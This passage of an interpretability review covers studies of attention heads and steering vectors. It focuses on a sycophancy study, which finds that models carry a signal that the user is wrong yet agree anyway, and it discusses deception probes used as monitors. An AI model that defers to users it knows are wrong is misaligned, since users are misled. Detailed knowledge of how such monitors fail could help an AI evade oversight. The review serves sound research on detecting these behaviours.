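Pandey's "sycophancy direction" separates prompts in which the user is wrong from those in which the user is right, regardless of the model's reply. The "lying direction" separates false statements from true ones, and Pandey explains that "lying" here means only a signal that distinguishes the two. "User-error direction" and "false-statement direction" are more accurate names, because neither distinction depends on the model being sycophantic or lying.

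To find the heads behind each direction, Pandey measured how much each head's output differed between wrong and right answers. If $\bar r^{+}$ and $\bar r^{-}$ are the averages of the head's attention-weighted values in the two conditions, its importance is

$$w = \big\| W_O(\bar r^{+} - \bar r^{-}) \big\|.$$

For a model with $N$ heads, Pandey took the top $\sqrt{N}$ (rounded up) for each format and counted the heads on both lists. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads, so each list contained 15. The lists shared 13 heads, compared with about $15^2/208 \approx 1.1$ expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%.

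Some heads change their output a lot in almost any comparison, so part of this overlap is generic. Pandey estimated that part using unrelated tasks, such as judging sentiment, and found an overlap of 4 to 7 times the level expected by chance. For tasks that involved correctness, the overlap was 12 to 25 times chance, so it seems to reflect something about correctness as well as general activity.

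On seven models, Pandey also ranked heads using prompts that told the model to lie. The overlap with the user-error ranking was lower in most of them, between 25% and 74%. These results are also harder to interpret because the honest and dishonest prompts differ in more than honesty. The dishonest prompt names a wrong answer for the model to assert, while the honest one only asks the question.

### Causal tests of the shared heads

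To test whether the rest of the model responds to the shared heads, Pandey intervened on them and on the user-error direction, and measured how often the model agreed with false beliefs.

| Intervention | Model | Agreement with false beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Set the shared heads' output to zero | Gemma 2 2B | Rose from 28% to 81% |
| Set the shared heads' output to zero | Qwen3-8B | Fell by 61 points |
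| Remove the user-error direction | Gemma 2 27B | Rose from 10.5% to 100% |
| Remove the user-error direction | Llama 3.3 70B | Rose by 27 points |
| Replace the shared heads' output with its average | Llama 3.1 70B | Rose by 3.5 points, within the margin of error |

The Gemma and Llama 3.3 results are consistent with the model using the signal to object. However, a model that had started saying "yes" to everything would also reach 100%, so the Gemma 2 27B result needs to be checked on cases where the user is right.

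Pandey found that Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on true-or-false statements was 69% before silencing the shared heads and 70% after, so the model hadn't become generally worse at judging facts. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge. But this result also weakens the claim that the model detects errors through the same circuit in both formats, because either other heads can take over or the model didn't depend on the shared heads to judge isolated statements.

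Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 50% both before and after the intervention, which is what guessing would give if half the statements were true. The unchanged accuracy is therefore not evidence that the intervention preserved knowledge. The intervention also had the opposite effect on agreement from the one in Gemma, so the shared heads don't have the same role across models.

On three small models, Pandey also patched the heads one at a time and ranked them by their effect on the output. The two formats shared 10 of their top 15 heads in Gemma 2 2B, 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama overlap is more than the 0.2 heads expected by chance, but a much smaller share than the 21 out of 32 that the output measure gave for the same model. Most of the larger models were studied only with the output measure and tests of the whole set of heads, so their true overlap could be smaller than it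 looks.

The strongest evidence for a shared mechanism comes from patching individual connections. In Gemma 2 2B, the effects of 275 connections had a correlation of 0.993 between the two formats. In Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, correlations between pairs of tasks, including instructed lying, ranged from 0.988 to 0.995. These results show that the most important connections were largely the same, but not that every connection behaves alike, because a few very strong connections can produce a correlation this high.

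In another test, which is harder to interpret, Pandey switched off all the attention heads and then restored the shared ones, starting with the most important. In Gemma 2 2B, restoring two heads was enough to bring agreement with false beliefs back to its normal rate. In Phi-4, restoring a single head produced a rate of 41%, although the intact model agreed only 1% of the time. In Gemma, agreement also rises when Pandey removes the shared heads from an intact model, so what these heads do depends on the rest of the network. Results from a model with nearly all its attention missing therefore reveal little about how the intact model works.

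### Whether the model knows that the user is wrong

Pandey concludes that models detect the user's error and agree anyway. This conclusion applies only to prompts on which the models agree, and Gemma 2 2B agreed with 28% of false beliefs in the main test. The user-error direction is an average over all prompts with false beliefs, so the signal could come mostly from prompts where the model detected the error and disagreed with the user.

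Qwen3-8B provides better evidence. It agreed with every false belief in a held-out set, but a probe trained on its activations to distinguish wrong users from right ones had an AUROC of 0.85 on true and false statements about other questions. Its activations therefore probably contain information about the error even when it agrees. However, the model also scored 50% on true-or-false questions, so it may be giving the same answer regardless of the input. In that case, its agreement would be weak evidence that it defers to users.

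The probe may also be detecting improbable text rather than error. A wrong answer to a trivia question is usually less probable as text than the right one, whether a user proposes it or it appears in a statement. Marks and Tegmark found that truth and probability were strongly correlated in their statements about cities. The comparison with sentiment and topic doesn't rule out this explanation.

Pandey also looked for signs that the model reaches the right answer and then overrides it. Pandey used the logit lens to score the model's answer at each layer, then compared prompts where the model objected with prompts where it agreed. In Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, the gap between the two groups peaked before the final layer, at 127% and 89% above its final value, respectively. In Llama 3.1 70B, it peaked at the final layer.

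Pandey takes the earlier peak as a sign of a late override. But the gap would also be large in the middle layers if the model already leaned towards the wrong answer on the prompts where it went on to agree. The scores on those prompts would have to favour the right answer first and the wrong one later to show an override.

A more direct test would use questions that the model answers correctly when nobody suggests an answer. The researcher would add a user's wrong answer and compare the user-error scores when the model agrees with those when it objects. Equally high scores would support the idea that the model detects the error but agrees anyway. Lower scores when it agrees would suggest that the user's claim had weakened the signal. So far, the evidence supports only the conclusion that the activations contain information that distinguishes wrong users from right ones, and that in some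 models this information affects whether the model objects.

Pandey's results also seem to conflict with those of Ying and colleagues, whose truth probes had an AUROC of only about 0.6 on sycophantic lies in chat models. Pandey's probes, trained on user errors and tested on statements, scored 0.83–0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth. Pandey explains the conflict by saying that ordinary probes pick up details specific to each task, while a difference in means captures what the tasks share. But according to the paper's appendix, the probes behind these scores used logistic regression on the full activations rather than a difference in means.

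A simpler explanation is that the two studies labelled their data differently. Ying and colleagues labelled an answer as a lie if the model had switched to an expert's wrong answer, so their labels depended on the model's behaviour. Pandey's labels depended only on whether the user's claim was true, which makes the task much closer to ordinary truth detection.

### What training changed

Pandey compared Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same base weights but newer post-training. Agreement with false beliefs fell from 39% to 3.5%, while the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72. Pandey also trained two small models to disagree with users who were wrong. Agreement fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral 7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma 2 2B, but the probes' AUROC changed by no more than 0.026.

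The paper concludes that training hides the circuit without removing it, and warns that the old behaviour might return under other prompts. That warning needs separate evidence, because finding the same heads after training doesn't show that the model still tends to agree with users. A model that corrects its users also has to tell when they are wrong, so we would expect successful training to preserve the heads that carry this information. Their presence does suggest that a probe for user errors could still work after such training, which is useful for monitoring.

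Two tasks that use the same heads need not involve the same concept, because heads can write different information in different directions. In Pandey's results on opinions, many of the same heads were also among the most important when a model agreed or disagreed with claims such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza". But the direction for opinions was nearly at right angles to the one for factual errors, with an absolute cosine similarity below 0.14. In the refusal study, however, vectors with low similarity used the same connections. Comparing only directions or only components could therefore lead a researcher to the wrong conclusion.

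### Steering vectors for reasoning

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) studied vectors that improve mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the vectors with reinforcement learning instead of extracting them from contrasting prompts. The training rewarded correct answers and adjusted one vector at a single layer, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

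Adding a vector at Qwen's last layer raised its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 14.3% to 29.4%, compared with 43.8% from training the whole model. Because no layers come after it, the vector can only change the probabilities of the next token, so the gain doesn't show that it represents careful reasoning. When Sinii and colleagues multiplied the vector by the unembedding matrix, the word "To" scored highest. In the model's answers, the vector mainly raised the probability of "To" as the first word.

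Starting each of Qwen's answers with "To", without the last-layer vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three-quarters of the vector's effect. Most of the vector's benefit in Qwen therefore comes from starting the answer with that word, presumably because solutions that begin this way tend to work through the problem. In Llama, the equivalent word was "Step", and the effects were smaller.

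The vector at the second-to-last layer passes through one more block. In Qwen, the researchers bypassed that block's attention and sent the vector directly to the MLP, which preserved more than half of its benefit. Also sending it to the values of one particular head restored the rest. As in the refusal study, a vector added at every token contributes the same thing through a head wherever the head attends, so attention patterns had little to do with the effect. In Llama, bypassing attention preserved about 70% of the benefit, and no single head accounted for the remainder.

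Following the vectors through the model also showed why they did poorly at some layers, which the accuracies alone could not show. Vectors at layers 23 and 24 of Qwen reached only about 21% accuracy, while those at layers 22 and 25 reached 35.5% and 38.2%. Sinii and colleagues traced the problem to the normalisation at the start of layer 25.

Vectors in Qwen's middle layers worked best, reaching about 40%, but the method was least informative there because the researchers could not trace the vectors' effect to a single component. They also found that when an early vector's effect reached a later layer, it was nearly at right angles to the vector trained there. Vectors from different layers may therefore improve reasoning in different ways. Refusal vectors from different layers may not share a circuit either, and Cheng and colleagues could not check this because they tested only one layer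 per model.

### Concept-aligned heads and better detection

Goldberg and colleagues provide the clearest case of an analysis of attention heads leading to a better readout. They showed that a head that reads and writes the same concept direction increases the gaps between tokens' scores. Their theory also predicts that the gaps among the highest scores grow fastest at first, when a few tokens score far above the others, so the most reliable evidence for a concept should be in a few tokens with very high scores.

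Their measurements fitted this prediction. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens labelled with a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens without it. But most texts and images that contained the concept had at least one such token. Goldberg and colleagues therefore scored each text or image by its highest token score instead of the average. Suppose one token in a 20-token text scores 6 and the rest score 0. The text's average is 0.3, which is lower than that of a text where every token has a meaningless score of 0.4. Using the highest scores, 6 and 0.4, correctly ranks the first text above the second.

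The F1 score for detection is high only if a detector finds most examples of a concept and raises few false alarms. On COCO, a collection of labelled photographs, using the highest score to detect concepts gave an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for using the average and 0.69 for asking the model directly. On a set of texts labelled with emotions, using the highest score gave 0.45, compared with 0.28 for the average and 0.35 for the best alternative.

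However, earlier researchers had already used the highest score, and using it doesn't require a theory of attention heads. The theory explains why the highest score should work. It also explains when it might stop working, because the same process eventually makes the highest scores nearly equal in relative terms. The theory doesn't explain where the first differences between tokens come from.

The concepts were mostly objects, materials, emotions and parts of arguments, which often belong to particular words or image regions. A lie may instead depend on a whole statement and its context. Apollo Research's deception probes average scores over tokens, and it would be easy to test whether using the highest score works better. Using the highest score might produce more false alarms, though, since a long honest answer has more chances to contain one high-scoring token.

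### What the circuit work added

The studies had different aims, so their results are easier to compare by what each finding changed and whether a simpler method could have produced it.

| Finding | What it added | Was there a simpler way? |
|---|---|---|
| Dissimilar refusal vectors use the same connections | Explained why they have similar effects | Steering tests show the similar effects, but not the shared route |
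| A reasoning vector mostly promotes one opening word | Corrected a likely misreading of the vector | Yes, reading the vector through the unembedding and testing the word |
| Normalisation weakens the vectors at two layers | Explained a failure of steering | Testing each layer finds the failure, but not its cause |
| The highest token scores are the most reliable | Improved detection | Yes, comparing several ways to combine scores |
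| Few entries of a refusal vector matter | Allowed a sparser vector | Largely, by removing the smallest entries |
| The same heads respond to wrong users and false statements | Suggested a shared signal | Testing a probe on both tasks shows shared information, but not shared heads |

Circuit work was most useful for explaining results that researchers already had. The practical improvements were smaller, or researchers could have found them by trying a few alternatives. None of the studies used a circuit to predict a detector's failures before testing it, which would matter most for detecting deception.

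To explain why a deception probe used as a monitor gives a high score, a researcher has to trace backwards from the score to what produced it. The refusal and reasoning studies traced forwards, following an artificial vector from the layer where researchers added it through to the output. The sycophancy study comes closest to tracing backwards, because it ranks heads by what they write on ordinary prompts, but it doesn't trace how those heads get the information that an answer is wrong.

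The small size of the models tested also limits the conclusions. The refusal and reasoning studies used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Goldberg and colleagues used none larger than 11 billion. Pandey included models with up to 72 billion, but the most precise tests covered only the smaller ones. Patching every head separately would have taken over 50 hours of GPU time for each model with 32 billion parameters or more. A large company could easily afford that, so cost alone doesn't explain why there has been so little testing at this size.

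A more serious problem is that replacing the shared heads' output with its average had a clear effect in Mistral 7B but not in either 70-billion-parameter Llama. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, meaning that other components do the same work. That is plausible, given the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues found, but the result would be the same if the heads mattered less in the larger models. Telling these explanations apart would require finding any components that take over and disabling them along with the shared heads.

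The concepts chosen for these studies are probably well suited to circuit analysis. Cheng and colleagues chose refusal partly because steering it works so well, and they acknowledge that some of their findings may apply only to refusal. A model usually shows within a few words whether it is refusing, so researchers can measure the effect on individual tokens. The sycophancy prompts likewise ask for a yes or no. A deceptive answer may contain no false word and no typical opening, so it is much harder to choose a measure that a circuit should explain.

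Work on directions alone covers far more concepts than circuit studies do. Scherbakov and colleagues found at least one clear example in real conversations or web text for each of their 1,036 pairs of concepts, in all three model families they tested. Steering at the best layer and strength scored between 1.18 and 1.27 out of 2 on average. Circuit studies have examined only a handful of concepts, mostly easy ones to measure, so their successes are weak evidence of how often tracing would help with a concept chosen at random from Scherbakov and colleagues' list.
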